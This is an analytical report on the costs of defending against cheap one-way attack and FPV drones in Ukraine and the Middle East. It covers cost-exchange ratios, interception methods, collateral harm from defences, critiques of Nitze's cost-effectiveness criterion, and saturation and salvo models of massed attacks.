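# Cost-Exchange Ratios and Collateral Costs of Defending Against Cheap Autonomous Attacks

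## Cheap attack drones and the two costs of stopping them

A cheap attack drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries an explosive to its target and is destroyed in the blast. Russia has launched long-range attack drones at Ukrainian cities since 2022, both armies use smaller ones in huge numbers at the front, and Iran launched attack drones at the Gulf states in 2026. Defenders often stop most of them, but may spend far more on stopping an attack than the attacker spent on mounting it. Analysts express this as the cost-exchange ratio, which is the defender's spending divided by the attacker's, so a figure above 1 favours the attacker. The defence may also harm the defender's own troops and equipment, or civilians and the services they rely on, and this harm is called the collateral cost.

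### Two kinds of drone

The long-range kind is the one-way attack drone, which flies to a distant target and explodes. Iran's Shahed-136 and its Russian version, the Geran-2, are the standard examples. The Open Source Munitions Portal (OSMP) lists the Shahed-136 as 3.5 metres long with a 2.5-metre wingspan, a range of 1,000 to 2,000 km and a warhead of up to 50 kg. It is slow, at about 185 km/h, and its main attraction is its low price. Reed (2026), in *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone*, a brief for the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, put the price at $20,000 to $50,000. Defenders fire interceptors at it, meaning anything launched to destroy an incoming weapon, and these cost from tens of thousands of dollars to several million each.

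That price range applies to the propeller model, but Russia now also launches jet-powered drones. According to *From Shahed to Geran*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Russia received its first Shaheds in August 2022, signed a $1.75 billion deal to build them at home, and introduced two jet-powered models on new airframes in 2026. The Geran-4 reaches about 500 km/h, and the Geran-5 is shaped like a cruise missile. President Zelensky said Russia launched about 800 jet-powered drones in four days at the end of August (Basmat, 2026, *800 Russian jet-powered drones launched over 4 days*). Higher speed gives the defender less time to react and puts the drone out of reach of some of the cheapest weapons.

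The short-range kind is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot wearing video goggles steers through its camera. A radio-controlled one can cost as little as $350, according to the Kyiv Independent, and in many sectors it now reaches about 20 km. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, reports that Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, and that Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. Molloy attributes roughly 80% of battlefield casualties to tactical drones. Most FPV drones receive commands and send video over a radio link, but some use a hair-thin fibre-optic cable that trails behind them.

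### What "autonomous" means in practice

Autonomy covers several abilities, and a drone can have one without the others. The original Shahed was autonomous only in the sense that nobody controlled it after launch. It followed a stored route using satellite signals and an inertial unit, which estimates position from the drone's own movement, but it could not search for targets. In 2025 Russia added modems to the Geran that pass signals from drone to drone, so that a person in Russia can watch live video and redirect the aircraft in flight. CSIS found these modems on every Geran series by early 2026. Drones with the modems are less autonomous than the first Shaheds but much more flexible.

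Some attack drones can also navigate without satellites. A camera compares the ground below with stored pictures, which makes jamming satellite signals less effective. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reported this on Geran drones in October. Cheap drones can now use a technique that is decades old. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles matched images of terrain in the 1980s.

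Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a weapon over the last stretch without a pilot. The pilot picks a target on the screen while the video link still works, and the drone keeps heading for it after the link fails. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), large-scale use began in 2025 on Ukrainian FPV drones and in 2026 on larger drones that strike supply roads. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, the founder of a firm that sells such software said it had raised one brigade's hit rate from 20% to 80%. The figure is preliminary and comes from the seller, but an improvement is believable because front-line jamming had been defeating a large share of ordinary FPV drones.

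In all of this a person still chooses the target, but software chose it on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the drone flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. Ukrainian specialists who examined the wreckage found no antennas for an operator's signal, but they did find code listing the kinds of object the software had learned to attack. An operator had apparently set the petrol station as the destination and left the drone, which was looking for propane tanks, to choose the final target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that it never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a building on the way.

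Five months later this no longer looks like a single experiment. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that on 2 December Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system. She adds that some Russian designs can find and select targets without an operator, but this does not establish that the drones over Kyiv did so. Ukraine runs its own tests of target selection in occupied Crimea. There is no public count of how many drones on either side fly this way.

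Swarms are the most contested item. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, head of electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, defines swarming as AI software coordinating several drones in a strike without an operator. In July 2026, he told Rozouvan in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* that Russia could not yet do this, and that the software existed but was "not combat proven yet". Launching hundreds of drones together does not count as swarming. He said the drones arrive spread out after a 200 km flight, which gives the defenders time to react.

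The article *Drone Swarms Go to War* conflicts with him on the second point. It describes small Ukrainian squads using software from the startup Swarmer that lets their drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when. Some of the confusion probably comes from systems that only resemble swarms. In the system described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), one operator marks an area on a map, and software plots routes that avoid collisions. The group flies there without satellite navigation, and the operator then controls each drone manually for the last minutes. Ukrainian units use this system to deliver cargo. Small coordinated groups therefore seem to be in limited use in late 2026, and nobody has documented a large swarm in combat.

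### Ways of stopping a drone

A defence's kill probability is the chance that one shot destroys its target, and its leak rate is the share of attacking weapons that get through. A defender can lower the leak rate without improving the kill probability by firing more than once at each drone. Two independent shots, each with a 50% kill probability, stop three drones in four on average but use twice the ammunition. Attackers raise the defender's costs further with decoys, which are cheap drones sent to draw fire away from the armed ones.

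Jamming drowns a radio link or navigation signal in noise. Spoofing sends false navigation signals, so that a drone misjudges its position. Both are forms of electronic warfare, and because neither uses up a projectile, each additional drone costs the defender almost nothing. A Ukrainian Air Force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare neutralised nearly half the Gerans on some nights. Russia has responded with antennas that cancel interference, which had 4 elements on the first Gerans and 16 in 2025. Jamming does not affect drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, and it is less effective against drones with terminal guidance. The noise also reaches every receiver on the same frequency, including friendly ones. Jamming or spoofing that disables equipment on the user's own side is called electronic fratricide.

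Guns fire the cheapest projectiles but have short range, so covering a city or a long front takes many guns. *Counter-UAS*, an article in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, lists some recent attempts to make guns hit more often. The US Army plans 30-millimetre shells that burst in the air, and it has issued rifle attachments that prevent firing until sensors calculate a probable hit. Ukraine has put guns on slow aircraft, including an An-28 utility plane whose crew shot down several drones in one sortie.

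Missile interceptors have a longer range and cost much more. An American AMRAAM air-to-air missile costs about $1 million and an AIM-9 about $500,000. The main attempt to lower the cost is APKWS, a kit that turns an unguided rocket into a laser-guided one, at about $35,000 for the complete round. Fighters and their missiles remain hard to replace against jet-powered drones. Fenbert (2026) reported in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* that F-16s account for 40% of Ukraine's kills of these drones, and that the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, also complained about the supply of F-16 missiles.

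Interceptor drones are small aircraft that chase and destroy other drones. Ukraine's models cost in the low thousands of dollars, which makes them the most promising defense, on price, against the propeller-driven Shahed. But most need a skilled pilot for the final approach, and Ukraine is short of such pilots. The models Ukraine prioritizes also fly at around 300 km/h, well below the top speed of a Geran-4. By October 2026 the Geran-5 had outpaced Ukraine's interceptor technology, according to *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (Rushton, 2026).

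Directed-energy weapons use lasers or microwaves instead of projectiles. A laser heats one drone at a time until part of it fails. A high-power microwave weapon disrupts onboard electronics and can disable many drones at once, including fibre-optic ones. AeroVironment, an American manufacturer, claims its newest laser costs less than $5 per shot, which presumably excludes the price of the laser itself. These weapons are entering service slowly, though Kryzhanivska reported in November 2026 that Ukraine's Blysk laser had shot down its first jet-powered Geran.

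### Money and harm

During the 2026 conflict with Iran, a British F-35B pilot destroyed two Shahed-type drones over Jordan with two ASRAAM air-to-air missiles. Inside Unmanned Systems estimates that the missiles cost at least ten times as much as the drones, a cost-exchange ratio of 10 or more. A defender can absorb that cost once, but it would be harder to sustain against hundreds of drones a week, and the defender might run out of missiles before running out of money.

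In the other case, from Kyiv, Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*, reported a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises President Zelensky on technology, that Russian drones knocked off target over the city now strike wherever they happen to be. He said electronic warfare can neither shoot these drones down nor redirect them. A defender can therefore spoil a drone's aim without controlling where the warhead lands. How much of that harm to attribute to the defence is arguable, since the warhead is Russian and an undisturbed drone would have hit something too, but the cost-exchange ratio leaves it out. Replacing the ASRAAMs with $35,000 rockets would have corrected most of the cost imbalance over Jordan, but it would not have reduced the damage from falling drones in Kyiv.

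### Kinds of evidence

Most interception figures come from one of the warring parties. Drapatyi said on 6 December 2026 that Ukraine was stopping 80% of jet-powered drones and 95 to 100% of propeller ones, depending on the weather. Zelensky had given a rate of about 55% for September's 2,730 jet-powered drones, which leaves some 1,230 that Ukraine did not intercept. These figures are far from pure propaganda, since a 45% leak rate is embarrassing to publish. But a government at war has reasons to reassure its public and to press its allies for missiles, and outsiders can seldom check what it counts as an interception or how many of the drones were decoys.

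Weapon tests produce better measurements than combat does, but under easier conditions. In August 2025 the Leonidas microwave weapon, made by the American company Epirus, defeated 49 drones in a single engagement, at a time and place its operators had prepared. Success in a test may not carry over to the field. When US Army soldiers tried a 50-kilowatt laser mounted on an armoured vehicle in the Middle East, press reports called the results unsatisfactory. Simulations can cover attacks larger than any test, but their results depend on the kill probabilities the modellers assume.

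Case reports can show that something happens, but not how often. The Zaporizhzhia strike is good evidence that a drone without an operator has killed civilians, but it cannot show how often such drones find their targets, because nobody outside Russia knows how many flew. Collateral damage from the defence is also hard to attribute. Goncharova and Farrell (2026), in *Explosions, jet-powered drones rock Kyiv as rare hours-long Russian aerial attack continues*, reported debris in two districts and damage to two schools after an attack on Kyiv on 27 August 2026. Such debris may come from a weapon that got through, from one that the defenders shot down, or from the missile that shot it down, and only the last two count as collateral damage from the defence.

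Price estimates are often less reliable than they look. Outside analysts don't have the production accounts for the Geran, the Russian version of the Shahed, and some think it costs more than the usual estimate of $20,000 to $50,000. Even a known price depends on what it includes. The APKWS guidance kit costs $15,000 to $20,000, but a complete round with the rocket motor and warhead costs about $35,000. Firing one complete round at one Shahed gives a cost-exchange ratio of 1.75 if the Shahed costs $20,000 and 0.7 if it costs $50,000, so the estimate used determines whether a successful shot favours the attacker or the defender.

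## The arithmetic of cost exchange

People were comparing the price of a defence with the price of beating it before attack drones existed. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, President Reagan's special adviser on arms control, gave a speech in Philadelphia about nuclear missiles. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, Reagan wanted both deep cuts in nuclear arms and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting missiles down. The Soviet Union argued that these aims conflicted, because it would have to build more missiles if SDI went ahead.

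Nitze's conditions for going ahead with a defence addressed this worry. According to *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022), a defence had to be effective, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin". In 1985 Nitze explained that adding to the defence had to be cheap enough to leave the other side no incentive to add to its offence. He restated the condition in 1986, saying that a defence had to stay effective for less money than the offence would need to spend on countermeasures and extra missiles to overcome it. He thought the test also applied to other military systems.

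The 1986 version compares only costs, while the 1985 version also depends on what the attacker wants, since a determined attacker may keep adding weapons even when each one costs far more to add than to stop. Both versions use marginal costs, comparing the cost of stopping one more missile with the cost of adding one. They leave out the cost of a radar the defender already owns, but they count a new radar if a larger attack requires one. News reports about drones give a cruder figure, usually the price of one interceptor divided by the price of one drone, and both prices are uncertain.

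### What a Shahed costs

CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* explains where estimates such as the usual $20,000 to $50,000 come from. An Israeli missile expert suggested $20,000 to $30,000 in January 2023, while a British analyst who had inspected the parts of a captured drone put the price closer to $80,000. Forbes Ukraine uses $50,000 to calculate the cost of Russian attacks. CSIS chose $35,000, the midpoint between $20,000 and $50,000. It considered this rather high because Russia was by then building the drones at home with cheap labour, Chinese components and a simplified engine. The $35,000 figure is based on guesses, but it is reasonable to use in calculations.

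Leaked contract documents give much higher prices. In early 2024 a hacking group released files that it said came from a front company of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to The War Zone's *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?*, Iran first asked Russia for $375,000 per drone and settled for $193,000 each on an order of 6,000. Defense One (2024) describes the $193,000 as a fee for the licence and components, which explains much of the gap, since Russia was also buying the means to make drones. *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2024) also ties the $1.75 billion contract to 6,000 drones, or about $292,000 each.

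The more useful number in the leak is a forecast of $48,800 per drone once Russia made nearly everything itself. The War Zone could not authenticate the files but found a price around $50,000 realistic. It also reported the argument that the engine alone would take up most of a $20,000 budget, since the German engine that Iran copied sells for $12,000 to $17,000 and a Chinese company advertised the copy at $13,580. This is limited evidence against the lowest estimates, because a factory that makes its own engines by the thousand doesn't pay the advertised price. According to Khomenko's *From $300K to $70K*, Ukrainian military intelligence put the Russian-made drone at about $70,000 in 2025.

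Iran's own drones may be far cheaper. Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) reports a figure of 6 billion rials, about $4,000, from an academic in Tehran who had asked around. It also estimates a cost of about $7,000 by comparison with tractors. A basic tractor costs about five times as much to make in the United States as in Iran, and LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed, costs $35,000. Both figures rest on thin evidence, one on an anonymous contact and the other on a single tractor comparison, and the fall of the rial makes everything Iranian look cheap in dollars. But the article is probably right that a dollar price is a poor measure of the burden on a country that pays its workers in its own currency. It estimates that a Shahed takes about as much labour and material as a tractor, and one Iranian company makes 35,000 tractors a year.

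Uncertainty about the drone's price hardly matters when the interceptor is expensive. A $1 million missile costs 50 times as much as a $20,000 drone and 12.5 times as much as an $80,000 one, so the defender loses the exchange either way. The uncertainty matters only when the two prices are close, as with the $35,000 guided rocket. An interceptor drone that costs $6,667 per kill is cheaper than a $35,000 Geran but more expensive than a $4,000 Shahed.

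Russia's jet-powered drones cost several times as much as its propeller-driven ones, according to estimates in Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026). The attacker's costs are therefore rising too, and cost-exchange calculations must include this increase.

### What the missiles cost

US missile prices are public, but each missile has several, depending on the budget year, whether the price is adjusted for inflation and whether it includes development. For the PAC-3, the more capable of the Patriot system's missiles, CSIS used "over 3 million dollars". The Department of Defense's *FY2027 Weapons* (2026) requests $13.96 billion for 3,203 of the newest version, the PAC-3 MSE, or about $4.4 million each. The 357 missiles in the 2026 budget cost about $4.6 million each. The department's *Modernized Selected Acquisition Report* (2023) gives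 an average of $4.81 million over the whole programme, which becomes $3.78 million in 2014 dollars, or $5.07 million with development included.

NASAMS, a ground launcher that Ukraine uses, fires missiles designed for fighter aircraft. CSIS put the cost of one of them, the AIM-9X, at slightly over $1 million, which looks high. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the US Air Force asked for 648 at $419 million, or about $647,000 each, and *The Cost of Interception* (Pryhodko, 2026) gives $500,000 to $550,000 without spares and support. The launcher's other missile, the AMRAAM, costs more. *Air Force Munitions Gets Big Boost from Reconciliation*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports an order of 483 for $665 million, or about $1.38 million each. Pryhodko says foreign buyers pay $2 million to $2.7 million because their contracts include more support.

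The example below uses $3 million for a Patriot missile and $1 million for a NASAMS missile. The Patriot figure is out of date, but the higher current price would only strengthen the result. The NASAMS figure lies between the American prices of the two NASAMS missiles and is too low for a foreign buyer of AMRAAMs.

Interceptor drones are at the other end of the scale. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* that stopping one jet-powered Geran costs from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon.

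### From price to cost per kill

Let A be the price of one attacking drone, D the price of one interceptor and p the interceptor's kill probability. The simplest measure is the price ratio:

price ratio = D ÷ A

A $1 million missile against a $35,000 drone gives about 29. This assumes that the defender fires once at each drone and never misses. An interceptor with kill probability p needs 1 ÷ p shots per kill on average, which gives:

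cost per kill = D ÷ p

A $4,000 interceptor drone that hits 60% of the time costs an average of $6,667 per kill. This raises the cost-exchange ratio from 0.11 to 0.19, which still favours the defender.

When the defender fires several interceptors at the same drone, the chance that at least one of n shots hits is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 60%, two shots stop 84% of drones, three stop about 94% and four stop about 97%, so each extra shot adds less than the one before. A defender who checks the result of each shot and fires again only after a miss still pays $6,667 per kill. One who fires three at once spends $12,000 on every drone, or about $12,800 per kill. Faster drones leave less time to check between shots, so speed can roughly double the defender's cost per kill even if the interceptor's price and accuracy stay the same.

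The formula also assumes that the shots are independent, meaning that one miss does not make the next more likely. This is often false. If a drone is too fast for the interceptor, all three shots fail for the same reason, and firing more would not help. Calculating the success rate of several shots from a single-shot test result therefore tends to overstate how well the defence works.

Nitze's test also requires calculating what happens when the attack grows. Suppose the defender fires three interceptor drones at once at each of 100 attackers, and about six get through. If the attacker sends 200, three shots each would let about 13 through, so the defender has to fire four at each to keep the damage from rising. That takes 800 interceptors instead of 300. Each additional $35,000 drone therefore requires five more interceptors, which cost $20,000. The ratio is 0.57 at the margin, compared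 with 0.34 for the original attack. This defence passes the 1986 test, but by less than the average ratio suggests.

The attacker can do a similar sum. If L is the leak rate, then:

attacker's cost per hit = A ÷ L

With $35,000 drones and a 10% leak rate, each hit costs the attacker $350,000, the figure CSIS reached for Russia's campaign up to the end of 2024. Halving the leak rate to 5% doubles that cost to $700,000. When interception rates are already high, a small improvement in the defence greatly increases the attacker's cost per hit.

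This explains why Russia might pay more for jet engines. Meduza says only that a jet-powered drone costs "several times" as much as the old model, so this example assumes four times as much, or $140,000. At September's leak rate of 45%, each hit costs about $311,000, slightly less than the $350,000 for a hit with a $35,000 drone at a 10% leak rate. If the 80% interception rate that Ukraine's commander-in-chief claimed in December is right, the jet-powered drone's cost per hit has since risen to $700,000, twice that of the old drone at a 10% leak rate.

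### A worked example

An attack by 100 drones at $35,000 each would cost the attacker $3.5 million. If every drone that got through did $2 million of damage, the attack would do $200 million of damage against no defence. A defence that stopped 90% of the drones would let ten through, and they would do $20 million of damage. The defence would therefore avert $180 million of damage, or $1.8 million for every drone in the attack.

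A defence passes the price test if it costs less than the attack. It passes the damage-averted test if it costs less than the damage it prevents, here $1.8 million per drone. The table applies both tests to three defences that each stop 90% of drones and differ only in cost.

| Defence | Spending on 100 drones | Cost-exchange ratio | Price test | Spending per drone | Damage-averted test | Spending plus remaining damage |
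|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | – | – | $0 | – | $200 million |
| Two $3 million missiles per drone | $600 million | 171 | Fails | $6 million | Fails | $620 million |
| One $1 million missile per drone | $100 million | 29 | Fails | $1 million | Passes | $120 million |
| $4,000 interceptor drones that hit 60% of the time | $0.6 million | 0.17 | Passes | $6,000 | Passes | $20.6 million |

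The interceptor drones need 150 shots to make 90 kills, which accounts for the $0.6 million. This assumes the defence has time for up to three attempts against most of the attacking drones. With time for only two, it would stop 84% of them and the remaining damage would rise to $32 million, still much better than the missiles' result.

The defender would lose less money by not firing than by using a pair of $3 million missiles on each drone. Even if the missiles stopped all 100 drones, they would avert $200 million in damage at a cost of $600 million. The $1 million missile fails the price test, since the defender spends 29 times as much as the attacker, but it is a sound purchase by the damage-averted test because it leaves the defender $80 million better off than having no defence.

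These results depend on the assumption that a drone that gets through does $2 million of damage. The $1 million missile breaks even at about $1.1 million of damage, and the pair of $3 million missiles at about $6.7 million. Drones that hit a large transformer or a fuel depot may well do more than $6.7 million of damage, but many others will hit a field or a garage roof. The interceptor drones break even below $7,000, so the damage estimate hardly matters for them. Money is also a poor measure of people killed, and a government that puts a high value on lives will rightly fire at drones even when interception costs more than the expected damage in the table.

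### Decoys, radars, crews and collateral harm

The example leaves out several costs, some of which can reverse its results. Suppose the attacker adds one $5,000 decoy for each armed drone and the defender cannot tell them apart. The attack now costs $4 million. The defender fires 200 of the $1 million missiles, so the cost-exchange ratio rises from 29 to 50. The damage averted is still $180 million, because decoys do no damage, but the missile defence now costs $200 million and fails the test it passed before. The interceptor drones now cost $1.2 million, twice as much as before, but still pass both tests. Decoys therefore add to the defender's costs roughly in proportion to the price of each shot.

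Decoys also distort the statistics. CSIS warned that its data did not separate armed Shaheds from decoys and cheaper drones. If many of the intercepted aircraft were decoys, Russia paid less than $350,000 per hit.

Radars, command posts and crews are fixed costs, which the defender pays however many drones arrive. Spread over the kills, they add to the cost of each one:

full cost per kill = (D ÷ p) + (fixed costs ÷ number of kills)

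Suppose a network of radars and crews for interceptor drones costs $50 million a year. If it stops 5,000 drones a year, it adds $10,000 to the cost of each kill. The full cost per kill is then about $16,700, less than half the price of a Geran. If it stops only 500, the full cost is about $107,000 and the cost-exchange ratio is 3. Cheap interceptors therefore keep the full cost per kill low mainly for a defender under constant attack. For a country that has to guard many places against rare attacks, the price of the interceptors may be a minor part of the total cost.

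Budgets give some idea of these costs. The Department of Defense is requesting $13.96 billion for PAC-3 missiles and $3.28 billion for new Patriot radars and upgrades, or about 23 cents for each dollar spent on missiles. Neither figure covers personnel, operation or maintenance. Training courses for Patriot crews last from 10 to nearly 36 weeks, depending on the job, according to the department's 2023 report on the missile. Pryhodko puts the total cost of a Patriot interception at $5 million to $10 million, including logistics and operations, but doesn't break the figure down, and part of the range may reflect the firing of a second missile.

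The damage-averted test should include collateral costs, which the cost-exchange ratio leaves out. If each interception causes an average of $50,000 in damage from falling debris, ninety interceptions cause $4.5 million in damage. That is small compared with the $180 million averted, but more than seven times the price of the interceptor drones. As interceptors get cheaper, this damage makes up a larger share of the total cost. Jamming can cost almost nothing per drone and still close an airport, and the resulting harm grows with the hours of jamming rather than the number of drones.

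### Objections to the ratio

Several analysts think the ratio does more harm than good. Wes Rumbaugh makes the practical case against it in CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, written when the US Navy was defending merchant ships in the Red Sea against the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. News reports often contrasted a $2 million Standard Missile-2 with a $2,000 drone. Rumbaugh answers that a ship's commander seldom has a free choice of weapon. Cheap short-range weapons can protect the ship itself but not a merchant vessel some distance away. The ship also sails with missiles loaded in port, which the navy chooses for the most dangerous threat the ship might meet, so the commander may fire an expensive missile at a drone because nothing cheaper is on board.

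Rumbaugh also argues that the cost of an interceptor should be compared with the value of what it protects, rather than with the price of the drone. The Red Sea carried about 10% of the world's seaborne trade in 2023, and a destroyer costs about $2 billion. When the USS Gravely used its cheap close-range gun against an anti-ship missile, it saved money but let the missile come within a mile of the ship and its crew.

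This restates the damage-averted test and is partly right, but the test should use the expected loss from one drone, not the full value of what is being defended. The expected loss is the chance of a hit multiplied by the loss from a hit. A single drone would not have stopped a tenth of the world's trade, and a 40-kilogram warhead is unlikely to sink a destroyer. If a drone had a 10% chance of hitting a ship and would do $200 million of damage, the expected loss would be $20 million, which easily justifies a $2 million missile even without counting any effect on world trade.

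Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defence officer, extends this argument in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He treats air defence as a problem of reliability, in which one failure can be a disaster, and wants to compare the cost of an interceptor with "the loss it prevents". His main example is the night in October 2024 when Iran fired 200 ballistic missiles at Israel. Had 10% reached their targets, twenty 750-kilogram warheads would have exploded in crowded cities. No cheap weapon can stop such missiles. He adds that long-range interceptors also keep enemy bombers away, a benefit that exchange ratios leave out.

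Mitchell concedes, however, that using a PAC-3 against a $500 drone is unsustainable, and he agrees with Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, that cheaper weapons should be used instead. He fears that officials will apply the same logic to the missiles that stop ballistic weapons. That is a fair warning about procurement, but it doesn't change the cost comparison for drones.

His case for layers, in which cheap weapons stop most of an attack and expensive ones deal with the rest, also exposes a flaw in the ratio. Suppose that in the worked example interceptor drones stop 90 of the 100 attackers, and the defender fires one $1 million missile, with a 90% kill probability, at each of the remaining ten. The defender spends $10.6 million and suffers about $2 million of damage, for a total of $12.6 million, compared with $20.6 million using interceptor drones alone. Yet the cost-exchange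 ratio worsens from 0.17 to about 3. A commander trying to minimise the ratio would hold back the missiles and lose an extra $8 million.

Costlow, a former Pentagon missile defence official, attacks Nitze's criterion itself. He finds four assumptions in it:

- that the attacker knows the true exchange ratio
- that it wants to pay for weapons to overcome the defence
- that it can afford to
- that it does not already believe that it can get through

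He also argues that nobody judges other weapons this way. The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford cost about $13 billion, and a weapon that could sink it surely costs far less, but the United States still builds carriers. If a defence stopped ten North Korean warheads headed for American cities, nobody would complain that the interceptors cost more than the warheads.

This argument is persuasive for nuclear missiles, because each warhead could do enormous damage and the attack might never come. In Ukraine, however, Russia has had years to learn what its drones cost and how many get through. It clearly wants to send more, and it has found the money so far. The carrier comparison doesn't fit interceptors well either, since a carrier survives its missions and an interceptor is used only once. Costlow accepts that cost matters and objects only to rejecting a defense on cost alone. The $1 million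 missile in the example supports this view, since it fails the cost-exchange test and is still worth firing.

### Running out of money or missiles

A defence can pass the damage-averted test and still be unaffordable, because the savings go to power companies, shipowners and householders while the defence ministry pays the bill. If the attack in the example came every week, the $1 million missiles would avert about $9.4 billion of damage a year and cost $5.2 billion, which the ministry might not have. The defender would also need 5,200 missiles a year. US production of the AIM-9X is 137 a month, according to CSIS, which is less than a third of that rate, and other buyers want them too.

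According to *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026), the United States and its allies used billions of dollars' worth of missiles in the first three days of the 2026 war with Iran, then asked Ukraine for help with cheap interceptors.

Scarcity also changes what a missile costs. Suppose that a Patriot missile has a 70% chance of stopping a ballistic missile that would do $50 million of damage. If the defender cannot replace the Patriot in time, firing it at a drone gives up an expected $35 million of prevented damage, regardless of its purchase price. During a shortage, it makes sense to save each missile for the target where it prevents the most damage and to let some weapons through. In October 2024, according to Mitchell, Israel deliberately let through some missiles that it judged less destructive.

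What a defender can sustain therefore depends on both budgets as well as on the ratio. A defender can keep paying as long as:

cost-exchange ratio < defender's budget ÷ attacker's budget

The richer a defender is relative to its attacker, the higher the cost-exchange ratio it can afford, and a poor defender may need a ratio well below 1. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports President Zelensky's claim, based on captured internal documents, that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons in 2027. If the claim is right, a defence with a ratio of 10 would need $120 billion to match that spending, more than a quarter of the Pentagon's $413 billion procurement request for 2027. At the interceptor drones' ratio of 0.17, it would need about $2 billion, but only if the interceptors could catch the jet-powered drones, which they probably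 can't at the price the example assumes.

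## Simulations of massed drone attacks

Cost per kill does not measure how many targets a defence can engage at once. A radar can track only so many drones, a launcher needs time to reload, and a pilot can steer only one interceptor drone at a time. Once they are all busy, which military planners call saturation, the remaining drones get through however cheap the interceptors are.

Suppose a defence can engage 40 targets in one attack, with a kill probability of 0.9 against each. If 30 drones attack, it engages all of them and, on average, three get through. If 60 attack, it engages 40 and destroys 36 on average, so 24 get through. Doubling the number of drones therefore lets eight times as many through. The table adds prices to this example, assuming $35,000 drones and one $4,000 interceptor fired at each target engaged.

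| Attacking drones | Destroyed | Leaked through | Attacker's cost per hit | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 3 | $350,000 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 36 | 4 | $350,000 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 36 | 24 | $87,500 | 0.08 |
| 80 | 36 | 44 | about $64,000 | 0.06 |

The defender spends nothing on drones it fails to engage, so the cost-exchange ratio improves for the defender as its defence collapses. Beyond the fortieth drone, the attacker gets another hit for every extra $35,000 it spends. A ratio measured in small attacks is therefore a poor guide to large ones.

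The limit applies to drones that arrive together. If the 60 drones came in two waves of 30, far enough apart for the crews to reload, only six would get through. This matters because, according to Colonel Pavlenko, Russian drones arrive spread out after a long flight. More drones would get through if they flew faster. If jet-powered drones left the crews time for only 20 engagements, 12 out of 30 would get through instead of three.

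### The salvo model

Naval analysts had to think about saturation before drones made it a problem on land. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, a report for the US Navy, set out equations for two fleets that fire missiles at each other in salvos. He had first published them in 1986, because the older equations for gun battles assumed continuous fire. The losses of fleet B from one salvo by fleet A are:

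ΔB = (αA − b₃B) ÷ b₁

A and B are the numbers of ships in fleets A and B, α is the number of accurate missiles each A ship fires, b₃ is the number of missiles each B ship can shoot down, and b₁ is the number of hits needed to put a B ship out of action. A matching equation gives fleet A's losses.

Three ships that can each shoot down 12 missiles can stop a salvo of 36. If two hits disable a ship, a salvo of 42, only a sixth larger, puts six missiles through and disables all three. Hughes called such situations unstable and found that the risk of them grows as firepower increases relative to the ability to survive hits.

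He also found that the number of ships was consistently a fleet's most valuable attribute. If one fleet has twice as many ships as the other, each ship in the smaller fleet needs twice the firepower, twice the defensive capacity and twice the staying power to fight on equal terms.

Only half of the model is needed for one-way attack drones, since the drones don't defend themselves and a city doesn't fire back at the launch sites. The basic version also assumes that a defence stops everything up to its limit, so it would give no leakers for the attack by 30 drones in the example above, whereas a kill probability of 0.9 gives three.

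Hughes did not offer the model to predict battles, because he argued that no model, however detailed, can do so without the hit rates and timings that actually occur. He cited a 1990 thesis by T. R. Beall, who showed that simple equations could reproduce past naval battles when given those inputs. Armstrong (2004), in *Effects of lethality on naval combat models*, quotes a later warning from Hughes that results are "very parameter dependent".

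In a separate paper, Armstrong compared a version of the salvo model that allows for chance with repeated random simulations of 486 scenarios. The model's results generally agreed with the simulations, but less closely when the missiles' results were correlated, as they often are in drone defence.

### What happens when both sides grow

The salvo model gives the result of one exchange between forces of a given size. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides increase their investment in the same proportion. It argues that the ratio of attack to defence spending needed to win can change with the size of the contest, and that growth may first help the attacker and then the defender. Earlier scholars had often treated this ratio as fixed, so that if $3 million of attack beats $1 million of defence, $6 million must beat $2 million.

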